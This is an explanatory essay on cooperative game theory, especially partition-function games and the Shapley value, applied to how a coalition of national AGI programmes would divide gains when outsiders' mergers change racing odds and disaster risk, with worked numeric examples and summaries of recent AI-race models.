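# Partition-function games and the value of AGI coalitions when outsiders can organise against them

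## What does it mean to put a value on a coalition of AGI programmes?

Cooperative game theory is the mathematical study of groups that gain by acting together and must divide the gain. Economists have applied it to cartels, mergers and research joint ventures. Countries that think about pooling their programmes to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) face the same questions: how much the group would gain, what share each member should get, and whether some members would do better by leaving. The theory's standard tools answer these questions when a group's earnings depend only on who is in it. Partition-function games, which Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced in 1963, extend these tools by letting a group's earnings also depend on how everyone outside it organises.

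### AGI and joint projects

AGI has no agreed definition. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, gives the usual loose one: AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. People disagree about whether such AI already exists. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally "we're there". Neither man named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Researchers have no generally accepted test. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago, but that today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

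An economic definition of AGI is the most useful for dividing gains. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organisation Forethought defines AGI as a system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do, more cheaply than human experts at any level. This is a higher bar than many people have in mind, and it shows why a government might think of AGI as a prize. Some strategists believe that the first country to build it could dominate all the others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that this belief could itself set off an intense contest between the United States and China, though they see little sign so far that China is racing.

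Forethought defines a joint AGI project as one that the governments of several countries sponsor and meaningfully oversee. Proposals differ over which countries to include. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. Forethought would begin with nine democracies and invite China to join later as a non-founding member. The furthest-reaching proposals would concentrate advanced AI research in a single international monopoly, an idea that Rendall and colleagues trace back to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans for atomic energy.

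Much international cooperation on AI does not create a coalition of this kind. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a declaration on science in which they promised researchers wider access to AI tools, data and computing infrastructure. As IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes it, the pledge does not merge the countries' AI programmes, so the signatories have no common proceeds to divide.

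Members of a joint project contribute different amounts of money, chips and talent, and they have to agree on how to divide the proceeds before anyone knows what those will be. Under Forethought's plan, members also stop training frontier models outside the project, so a country that joins loses the programme it could otherwise have fallen back on and will want to know what it gets in return. The plan's draft treaty distributes profit in proportion to investment and gives the United States 52% of the equity, a figure that Forethought defends mainly on grounds of political feasibility. Game theory starts instead from what each country adds to the group and what it could get without the group.

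### Players, coalitions and worths

Suppose three states each run an AGI programme and are racing for a prize of 100. State A has 2 units of computing resources, and states B and C have 1 unit each. These numbers, and all the numbers that follow from them, are invented for illustration.

Each state is a player. A coalition is a group of players that acts as one and shares what it earns. A state on its own counts as a coalition of one, and all three states together form the full coalition, called the grand coalition in the literature. The worth of a coalition is the total expected gain it can secure and divide among its members. For example, if the whole prize is worth 100, a 40% chance of winning it is worth 40.

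| Coalition | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 40 | 10 | 10 | 72 | 72 | 20 | 100 |

A list like this, which gives each coalition exactly one worth, is called a characteristic function. The usual notation for the worth of coalition S is v(S), so v(AB) = 72.

The three states expect a total of 60 on their own and the full 100 together. One can think of the missing 40 as the loss from racing, through duplicated work, for instance, or the chance that haste causes an accident and nobody collects. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would divert time and resources from safety research and so make people more likely to lose control of the technology. The table also shows that A and B earn 22 more together than apart, as do A and C, while B and C gain nothing by joining each other.

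The theory also assumes that gains are transferable. Members can pass them around like money, so any split of the 100 is possible and only the total matters. This is reasonable for licence revenue or computing time, but less so for control, because a state that loses a vote on whether to release a dangerous model may not see money as compensation.

### The Shapley value

Paying each member what the project would lose without it would take more than the project is worth. If A left the full coalition, the project's worth would drop from 100 to 20, so A would get 80. If B or C left, it would drop to 72, so B and C would get 28 each. Those payments total 136. Paying each state only what it could earn alone would use up 60 and leave 40 unallocated.

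A state's contribution to a coalition depends on who is already there. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley dealt with this in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) by taking an average. Players join one at a time, and a player's value is the average of what it adds on arrival, taken over every possible order of joining. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described this as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random, where "marginal" refers to the difference the player makes by joining. Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008) calls the result "an a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player".

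Three states can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 32 | 28 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 28 | 32 |
| B, A, C | 62 | 10 | 28 |
| B, C, A | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 62 | 28 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 364 | 118 | 118 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 60.67 | 19.67 | 19.67 |

In the order B, A, C, B starts alone and adds 10. A then raises the worth from 10 to 72, adding 62, and C raises it from 72 to 100, adding 28. Every row sums to 100, so the averages do too. The orders are only a way to compute the averages, not a forecast of who would sign a treaty first.

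With more players the table soon becomes unwieldy, because ten states can join in more than 3.6 million orders. A formula, which Grabisch and Funaki, in *A Coalition Formation Value for Games in Partition Function Form*, set out before they move on to more general games, groups together the orders that give the same contribution:

Share of player i = the sum, over every coalition S that contains i, of (n − s)! (s − 1)! / n! × (v(S) − v(S without i))

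Here n is the number of players, s is the number of members of S, and the exclamation mark stands for a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The fraction is the share of all n! orders of arrival in which i completes S. In these orders, the other s − 1 members arrive before i and the n − s remaining players arrive after i, each group in any order.

With three players the fraction is 1/3 when i arrives first, 1/6 for each case in which i joins one particular other player, and 1/3 when i arrives last. For A this gives

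40/3 + 62/6 + 62/6 + 80/3 = 60.67

and for B

10/3 + 32/6 + 10/6 + 28/3 = 19.67.

C's sum is the same as B's, so A gets over three fifths of the prize with half of the computing resources. This is because B and C gain nothing from a partnership without A, as the table of worths shows.

### Why this average and not another

Shapley derived the formula from a few axioms, or conditions he thought a division should meet. The version now common has four.

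- Efficiency: the shares add up to the worth of the full coalition.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players take part in two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in the separate ones.

The Shapley value is the only division rule that meets all four axioms. Shapley's original list, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, had three because one axiom combined efficiency and the null player condition. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the four axioms don't have to be imposed on every possible game to single out the Shapley value. A negotiator who cares about only one game can apply them just to that game, its subgames, and the games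 formed by adding and subtracting these.

The three-state example shows how such mild conditions leave just one answer. We can break the game into pieces, each of which belongs to one coalition and adds its value only when all members of that coalition are together. A, B and C have single pieces of 40, 10 and 10. A and B earn 72 together, which is 22 more than the sum of their single pieces, so the pair has a piece of 22. A and C also have a piece of 22, and B and C have a piece of zero. These pieces add up to 104, but the full coalition is worth only 100, so the piece that belongs to all three states is −4.

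Each piece is a small game in which players outside the coalition are null players and get nothing. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the piece equally. By additivity, we can add up each player's shares, so A gets 40 + 11 + 11 − 1.33 = 60.67, and B and C get 10 + 11 − 1.33 = 19.67 each.

This argument relies heavily on additivity, which is also the hardest of the four axioms to defend as fair. Suppose that a joint project produces both medicines and defence software. Additivity treats a negotiation over both as if it were two separate negotiations. Real diplomats would trade a concession on one for a concession on the other, and could well end up with a different split.

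Efficiency divides the worth of the full coalition, so it assumes that everyone joins. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein suggest in *Extensions of the Shapley Value for Environments with Externalities* (2017) that this assumption suits games in which the full coalition produces the largest joint gain. The three-state example is such a game because the total is 100 when everyone joins, 82 if B or C stays out, and 60 if A does.

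### The core

A division can be fair by Shapley's standard and still fail to hold a project together, because some members might earn more by leaving. The core is the set of divisions under which no group of players could do better by leaving. The shares in such a division must add up to exactly the worth of the full coalition, and every possible group must receive at least its own worth.

The Shapley value passes this test in the example:

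| Group | Worth on its own | Receives under the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60.67 |
| B, or C | 10 | 19.67 |
| A and B, or A and C | 72 | 80.33 |
| B and C | 20 | 39.33 |

Many other divisions pass it too. A and B must get at least 72 between them, so C can get at most 28, and the same limit applies to B. Neither B nor C will take less than 10. Any division that gives B and C between 10 and 28 each, and A the rest, is in the core, so A's share can be anywhere from 44 to 80.

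That is a wide range, and several rules that a negotiator might propose fall inside it:

| Rule | A | B | C | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.33 | 33.33 | 33.33 | No |
| In proportion to computing resources | 50 | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| Own worth, plus an equal part of what is left | 53.33 | 23.33 | 23.33 | Yes |
| Shapley value | 60.67 | 19.67 | 19.67 | Yes |
| Loss to the project if the state left, minus an equal part of the excess | 68 | 16 | 16 | Yes |

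Equal shares are unstable because A can get 40 alone. Forethought's treaty would produce shares roughly in proportion to computing resources if each state's investment matched its resources. Those shares are stable here, but they give A 10.67 less than the Shapley value does. Grabisch and Funaki give formulas for the two rules on either side of the Shapley value in the table. One starts from what a state has before it joins anyone, and the other from what the others would lose if it left. With three players, the Shapley value is always halfway between the two.

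The core rules out some bad divisions, but it does not identify a good one, and the Shapley value is not always in it. In an example from Grabisch and Funaki, three players earn 90 together and nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 80 as a pair, players 1 and 3 earn 60, and players 2 and 3 earn 40. The Shapley value gives the three players 40, 30 and 20 respectively, so players 1 and 2 receive 70 between them when they could leave and earn 80. The only division in the core is 50, 30 and 10, which gives player 3 half of its Shapley value.

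### The assumption behind A's 40

These calculations all start from the characteristic function, which is accurate only when a group's earnings depend on its own members and nobody else. Macho-Stadler and colleagues give treaties as an example where this fails, because the signatories' gains can depend on whether the countries outside form their own union or stay separate.

In the three-state example, this problem doesn't affect the worths of the pairs, because the one outsider has no one left to join. It does affect the worths of the single states, especially A's. A's worth of 40 counts in both of the orders in which A comes first, and A compares its share with that figure when it considers going alone. Each point off the 40 would lower A's Shapley value by a third of a point and raise B's and C's by a sixth of a point each. Yet when A is alone, B and C may be running two small programmes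 that compete with each other, or a single programme as large as A's. Listing only one worth for A assumes that its prospects are the same in both cases.

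## How does a race make a coalition's worth depend on the countries outside it?

A is worth 40 if B and C run separate programmes, but 20 if they merge them. Both figures follow from two invented assumptions, one about who wins the race and one about whether it ends in disaster.

### Deriving the worths

The first assumption is that a coalition's chance of winning equals the square of its resources divided by the sum of the squares for all coalitions in the race. If the three states compete separately, their squared resources are 4, 1 and 1, so A has a 4/6 (66.7%) chance of winning, and B and C have a 1/6 chance each. If B and C merge, their combined 2 units square to 4, which makes them as likely to win as A.

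The second assumption is that a race can end in a disaster that leaves nobody with the prize, and that this is more likely when the race is close. A programme with no rivals always avoids disaster. Two programmes of unequal size have an 80% chance of avoiding it, because the leader can be somewhat cautious. The chance is 60% for three separate programmes and only 40% for two evenly matched ones, since neither of the two can slow down without falling behind. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) contains the related assumption that success becomes more likely the longer a developer works on safety before deployment.

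A coalition's worth is the prize of 100 multiplied by both chances:

| Who works together | Squared resources | Chance of winning | Chance of avoiding disaster | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4, 1, 1 | 66.7%, 16.7%, 16.7% | 60% | A 40, B 10, C 10 |
| A and B, against C | 9, 1 | 90%, 10% | 80% | AB 72, C 8 |
| A and C, against B | 9, 1 | 90%, 10% | 80% | AC 72, B 8 |
| B and C, against A | 4, 4 | 50%, 50% | 40% | A 20, BC 20 |
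| All three | 16 | 100% | 100% | ABC 100 |

The characteristic function for the three states took the worths of single states from the first row and the worths of pairs from the next three. Adding worths from different rows gives the wrong total when one state stays out of the full coalition and the other two remain together. If A stays out, it earns 20 and the pair earns 20, for a total of 40. The characteristic function gives 60 because it uses A's 40 from the first row. If B or C stays out, the total is 80, but the characteristic function gives 82.

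### Why A loses 20 when B and C merge

When B and C merge, A faces a stronger rival, and its chance of winning falls from 66.7% to 50%. That alone would reduce A's worth from 40 to 30. The merger also makes the race closer and therefore more dangerous, so the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 60% to 40%, which reduces A's worth further, to 20.

B loses much less when A and C merge. Its chance of winning falls from 16.7% to 10%, which alone would cut its worth from 10 to 6. But a race between 3 units and 1 unit isn't very close, so the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 60% to 80%, and B's worth is 8. The same goes for C when A and B merge.

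The loss due to each cause depends on which one we change first. If we change the risk of disaster first, A loses 13.33 from the closer race and 6.67 from the stronger rival. The total loss is 20 in either order.

Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. An externality is negative when a merger among outsiders lowers a coalition's worth, as every merger of two states does here.

B and C gain nothing by merging, because the greater danger cancels out the rise in their combined chance of winning from 33.3% to 50%. A and B gain 22 by merging, of which 4 comes from a better chance of winning and 18 from a safer race.

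The merger of B and C thus lowers the three states' total payoff by 20, and the whole loss falls on A. The usual assumptions about coalitions allow this. A game is superadditive if two coalitions that merge never earn less together than they did apart, and the three-state example meets this condition. *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2021) gives a starker case. Three players earn 3 each when they are separate, but any two who merge earn 7 together and leave the third with nothing, so the pair gains 1 while the outsider loses 3.

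### Increasing returns to pooled resources

The formula for winning comes from the economics of contests, which covers wars, election campaigns, lawsuits and strikes as well as races. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, attributes it to Gordon Tullock and writes it with an adjustable exponent m:

Chance of winning = (own resources)^m / (the sum of every contestant's resources^m)

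The three-state example uses m = 2. With m = 1, each contestant's chance of winning is its share of all the resources, so pooling gains nothing. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) shows this for three players with fixed resources. In the example, B and C would each have a 25% chance of winning alone. As allies they would have a 50% chance together, but they would then have to settle which of them gets the prize, and each would be back at 25%. The economist Kai Konrad named this the paradox of alliance formation.

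Pooling improves the odds only if merged resources count for more in the contest than the same resources do separately. Squaring resources has this effect, since B and C count for 1 + 1 = 2 apart and 4 together, while A and B count for 5 apart and 9 together. Such a contest has increasing returns to pooled resources, meaning that a coalition that doubles its resources more than doubles its weight. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, found that when three players compete for one prize, two of them will ally against the third if and only if the contest has increasing returns of some kind. The two weaker players tend to ally against the strongest.

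Bloch reports an example from Guofu Tan and Ruqu Wang that uses the same squared formula and involves no disasters. Three players have resources of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. If they all compete separately, the strongest has a 55% chance of winning. If the two weaker players ally, its chance falls to 42%, although its own resources haven't changed.

Returns to resources increase only up to a point. Against a rival with 2 units, a first unit of resources gives a 20% chance of winning, a second adds 30 percentage points, and a third adds only 19. Hirshleifer calculated that the curve for m = 2 is steepest where the chance of winning is 25%. B and C pass through this steep part of the curve when they merge against A, which is one reason their merger hurts A so much.

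Squaring would be a reasonable assumption for an AGI race if one large programme could train models that two programmes half its size could not, but a poor one if separate teams made faster progress by trying different ideas. Hirshleifer also doubts that chances always depend on the ratio of resources, because this implies that a side with no resources loses everything. For contests with imperfect information or places of refuge, he proposes a formula based on the difference in resources instead. Under that formula, too, A's chance of winning would generally change when B and C merge.

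A more basic objection to the example is that allies may make less effort. In *Olson vs. Coase*, Esteban and Sákovics (2002) model three players who each choose how much effort to make. Allies have no binding contract, and if they win, they fight each other for the prize. Esteban and Sákovics found that no two players would ever both want an alliance, and that the player facing an alliance always benefits from it. Each ally makes less effort because it has to share the prize or fight for it later. They conclude that the common assumption of superadditive worths is suspect.

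Alliances fare better in other models. Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, found that meaningful alliances can arise when the allies' efforts are moderately complementary. In Polborn and Polborn's *Power Consolidation* (2025), two players may join forces even when they expect to turn on each other afterwards. The three-state example avoids the problem by assuming that the members of a coalition act as one. Its numbers therefore describe a project whose treaty actually commits the members' resources. If members could quietly hold back chips or researchers, the worths of 72 and 100 would be too high.

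### When one number would be enough

Suppose a coalition's chance of winning is its share of all resources, and every race has the same 60% chance of avoiding disaster. A has half the resources, so it has a 50% chance of winning whether it faces two small programmes or one larger one. Its worth is 30 in both cases. B and C are each worth 15, whatever the other two countries do. A characteristic function would then describe the situation completely.

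Both changes are necessary for this result:

| Resources | Risk of disaster | A's worth when B and C are separate / merged | B's worth when A and C are separate / merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Varies with the race | 40 / 20 | 10 / 8 |
| Squared | Same in every race | 40 / 30 | 10 / 6 |
| Not squared | Varies with the race | 30 / 20 | 15 / 20 |
| Not squared | Same in every race | 30 / 30 | 15 / 15 |

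In the third row, B gains from the merger of A and C because the race becomes safer and B's chance of winning stays the same. An outsider can also gain for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Cooperation in a State of Anarchy* (Muthoo 2020), three players steal each other's output. When two of them agree to stop stealing from each other, the third has more to steal and less competition.

### Partitions and partition functions

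The way to keep track of all this is to record a separate worth for each arrangement of the outsiders. This was the idea of Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*. It involves three definitions:

- A partition is a complete division of all players into separate coalitions, some of which may have only one member. Three players have five partitions, which are the five rows of the table of worths.
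- An embedded coalition is a coalition together with the partition in which it stands. A facing B and C separately is one embedded coalition, and A facing the two of them merged is another.
- A partition function is a list that gives each embedded coalition a worth.

Pham Do and Norde (2002), in *The Shapley Value for Partition Function Form Games*, write w(S, κ) for the worth of coalition S in partition κ. In this notation, A's two worths are

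w(A, {A, B, C}) = 40 and w(A, {A, BC}) = 20.

Thrall and Lucas presented their theory as a generalisation of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, which was built on characteristic functions, and worked out the results for games with up to three players. Lucas and Maceli (1977), in *Discrete Partition Function Games*, credit Thrall with introducing the form and mention that Gamson had also suggested it. The definition is still in use, and *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) starts from it.

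A characteristic function is the special case in which each coalition has the same worth in every partition that contains it. A game has externalities if even one coalition has different worths in two partitions (Skibski 2011, *Steady Marginality*). The three-state example has externalities because A, B and C each have two worths.

This accuracy requires estimating a worth for every embedded coalition, rather than just for every coalition. Three players form 7 coalitions and 10 embedded coalitions, which is still manageable, but ten players form 1,023 coalitions and 562,595 embedded coalitions.

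### The missing input in the Shapley value

The Shapley formula needs one worth for each coalition, which for the three states means seven numbers:

| Needed | v(A) | v(B) | v(C) | v(AB) | v(AC) | v(BC) | v(ABC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 40 or 20 | 10 or 8 | 10 or 8 | 72 | 72 | 20 | 100 |

The calculation of A's Shapley value begins with v(A)/3, which requires a single value for v(A). The result is 60.67 if v(A) is 40, and 54 if v(A) is 20 and the other numbers stay the same. The formula doesn't include the partition, so it can't determine which value of v(A) to use.

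Imagining the players joining one by one doesn't help. When A joins first, we know that B and C are still outside, but not whether they are working together. This uncertainty also affects how much later players add. If B joins A, their joint worth is 72. B has added 32 if it would otherwise have stayed separate from C, but 52 if it would otherwise have merged with C. As Skibski points out, what a player contributes to a coalition depends on where the player would go after leaving.

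This also undermines the axioms behind the Shapley value. The null player axiom, for example, depends on what a player adds to each coalition, and it is no longer clear what "adds" means. Skibski notes that Shapley's axioms don't determine a unique division in games with externalities.

One could try to return to a single number by guessing what the outsiders will do, which game theorists call making a conjecture. According to Montero, players in these models usually expect either the worst or the best. Lucas and Maceli assume the worst case for each single player, which would give A a worth of 20, while the best case would give it 40. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* allows values in between by assigning probabilities to the outsiders' possible arrangements. If A thought B and C were equally likely to merge or stay apart, its worth would be 30.

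Montero observes that the optimistic and pessimistic conjectures both ignore what the outsiders want. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, describe a firm that considers staying out of a cartel and has to predict whether the remaining firms would form a smaller one. A must make the same kind of prediction about B and C if it considers going alone. Their interests don't settle the question, because they earn 20 between them whether they merge or not.

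## When does a merger of rivals hurt, and when does it help?

A loses 20 when B and C merge, but other outsiders gain from a merger. The definitions compare two partitions that differ by a single merger. Let κ be a partition that contains a coalition S and two other coalitions, T and U, and let κ′ be the same partition after T and U have merged. The merger has

- a negative externality on S if w(S, κ′) < w(S, κ)
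- a positive externality on S if w(S, κ′) > w(S, κ).

A game as a whole has negative externalities if some mergers lower an outsider's worth and none raises it, and positive externalities if some raise it and none lowers it. With three states there are three comparisons, one for each state that could be left out, and in the three-state example all three are negative. With four states there are 30, and their signs can differ.

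### Firms that gain when others merge

The standard example of a positive externality comes from Antoine Augustin Cournot's model of competition. Firms sell the same product, each decides how much to make, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is a − b × total output, and each unit costs c to make. If a firm expects its competitors to make Q units in total, it earns q(a − c − b(q + Q)) from making q units. This is largest when q = (a − c − bQ)/2b. If k competitors all follow that rule, each makes (a − c)/(b(k + 1)) units, earns (a − c)/(k + 1) on every unit, and so has a profit of

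(a − c)² / (b(k + 1)²).

With a − c = 1 and b = 1, three identical firms have these results:

| | Output of each competitor | Total output | Profit per unit | Profit of each competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Two firms merge | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| All three merge | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

When two firms merge, they cut their joint output from 1/2 to 1/3 to push up the price. The outsider gets the higher price and expands its output, so its profit rises by 78%. The merged firms earn 1/9 between them, less than the 1/8 they earned apart, so this game isn't superadditive.

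A merger that also makes production cheaper can turn the outsider's gain into a loss. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use a Cournot market as one of their examples of technological competition, with better technology lowering a firm's costs. Their formula for the profit of one of two firms is

(a − 2 × own unit cost + rival's unit cost)² / 9b.

Suppose the merger lowers the merged firm's unit cost by d. The outsider then earns (1 − d)²/9, which is more than 1/16 only if d is less than 1/4. The merged firm earns (1 + 2d)²/9, which is more than 1/8 once d exceeds about 0.03. A saving between about 0.03 and 1/4 therefore benefits every firm, while a larger one benefits the merged firm at the outsider's expense.

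States racing for a single prize have no common price, but they share the risk of disaster. If a merger makes the race safer, the outsider benefits without doing anything, just as the third firm benefits from a higher price. The merged programme's better chance of winning corresponds to the merged firms' cost saving.

### Both signs in one game

In the three-state example, a merger helps the outsider if it raises the chance of avoiding disaster by a larger factor than it lowers the outsider's chance of winning.

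A merger of B and C cuts A's chance of winning by a quarter. It also lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 60% to 40%, when that chance would have to rise to 80% for A to break even. If two evenly matched programmes had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, perhaps because they could agree on safety rules, the merger would raise A's value from 40 to 45.

A merger of A and C cannot benefit B, however much it improves safety. It cuts B's chance of winning from 16.7% to 10%, so the remaining race would have to be perfectly safe just for B to keep its worth of 10. The same is true for C when A and B merge. So if an even race is more than 80% safe, the game has a positive externality on A and negative ones on B and C.

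These results depend on the simplifying assumptions that a state gets nothing if it loses the race and that a disaster is no worse for it than losing. The table relaxes each assumption in turn, again with invented numbers.

| | A's worth when B and C are separate / merged | B's worth when A and C are separate / merged |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 / 20 | 10 / 8 |
| An even two-way race is 90% safe | 40 / 45 | 10 / 8 |
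| A disaster costs each state 20 | 32 / 8 | 2 / 4 |
| A loser gets 20 if the winner's AGI is safe | 44 / 24 | 20 / 22.4 |

In the last two rows the signs reverse, so B gains from a merger of the others and A loses. B had little chance of winning, so it cares more about whether the race ends safely, which the merger makes more likely. B gains from the merger if it would lose more than 10 in a disaster, only a tenth of the prize, or if losing safely is worth more than about 9 to it.

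A tenth of the prize is a low estimate of the harm from a catastrophe, so small states probably gain from mergers that give one racer a clear lead. Large states have more to fear from mergers that create an equal. Both conclusions assume that a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one, and that two racers are safer than three unless the two are evenly matched.

### Would a merger make the race safer?

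Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give some support to the idea that a race with fewer firms is safer. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, they model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Consolidation can improve welfare in their model, but only in some environments. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, adds that when there are few firms, giving them more resources can make the race safer, because they can work on safety as well as capabilities. A merger would reduce the number of firms and give one of them more resources.

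Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a similar result for identical AI labs. When one of N labs speeds up, it gets the full benefit of its improved chance of winning but takes account of only 1/N of the danger to them all. Adding labs therefore makes each one willing to accept more danger in exchange for speed. Gan illustrates the danger of racing with three labs in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms top experts in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, not findings, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

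Merged programmes can also share their safety research. In Gan's model, a year of this research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. If B and C kept their results secret from each other, each would have to do the research itself. Gan also considers a case where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added, so labs would slow down to the pace of the common rule. A merger of B and C ends the secrecy between them, but not between them and A.

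Leaks would make a stronger rival less threatening to A. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any technological lead short-lived. A programme staffed by two countries might be particularly hard to keep secret.

A would also have one programme to monitor instead of two. This could matter a great deal, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. But a merged programme could hide its work better, especially if it moved everything to a few secure sites.

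### What the two-player models find

The literature on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Its basic result, as summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, is that each racer can rationally cut its own safety investment to win, even though this may end in a calamity with no winner. More recently, researchers have modelled when the danger itself would make racers slow down.

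Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their speed at any time, from zero to a maximum of 1. At each moment, firm i earns a profit of

exp(αA_i − βA_j), with α > β > 0,

where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Meanwhile, safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of them, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end all profits for good. A firm's payoff is the total of its future profits, discounted for time and for the chance that a disaster has already happened.

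Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing (keeping level with safety where possible). The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the true, changing rate.

| Effective hazard | Which strategy can be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
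| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The cutoffs are easiest to understand when the hazard is constant. Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than that, both prefer a race to a joint slowdown. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress still reduces its profit. It will slow down alone only if the hazard is higher than this larger amount.

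When the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs, both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if the rival then keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

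Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a firm's capabilities become visible only after a lag L. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The lag does not matter if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, where firms cannot sustain pacing, or above the upper one, where they can. If the hazard is between the cutoffs and never rises above the upper one, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. A merger that made B and C's work easier to see could therefore help A, even though it gave A a stronger rival.

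Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cast doubt on whether an even race is the most dangerous. In their model, two states each choose once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if the AI escapes control. Racing improves a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses, but a winner that has raced loses control of its AI 15% of the time.

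Roussel and colleagues describe racing as the dominant outcome when the two states are nearly equal. Their formulas give a more complicated picture. The figures below are for a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little technological uncertainty (a value of 0.1 in their model):

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Racing is the only stable outcome if C is below | A mutual pause is stable if C is at least |
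|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 3.7 |

A mutual pause needs a smaller threatened loss, C, between equals than between a leader and a laggard. The laggard is the obstacle because it would probably lose if both paused, so it has more to gain from cutting corners. When the leader has a 90% chance of winning and C is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses while the laggard races on. Equals could still end up racing. If each has a 50% chance, mutual racing remains stable until C reaches about 8.9, so the outcome between 1.6 and 8.9 depends on whether the two states trust each other.

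A merger of B and C might therefore make it easier for A to reach an agreement with them. This can't happen in the three-state example, because an even race there has only a 40% chance of avoiding disaster. Sharing the benefits would also help. If the loser kept 30% of what the winner gets, a pause between equals would be stable from C = 0.8.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about the deterrent effect of disaster. Two states decide when to deploy AGI. V is the value of the prize, π the chance that the AGI is safe, S the share that goes to the follower, I the cost of deployment and D the cost of a catastrophe to each state. The payoffs are

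Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a state compares the two roles. Suppose that π is 80%, I is 10, D is 100 and the follower gets no share. Leading is better than following if V exceeds 12.5, but the leader expects to gain overall only if V exceeds 37.5. In the range between these values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe widens this region. Doubling D, for example, raises the upper limit to 62.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5.

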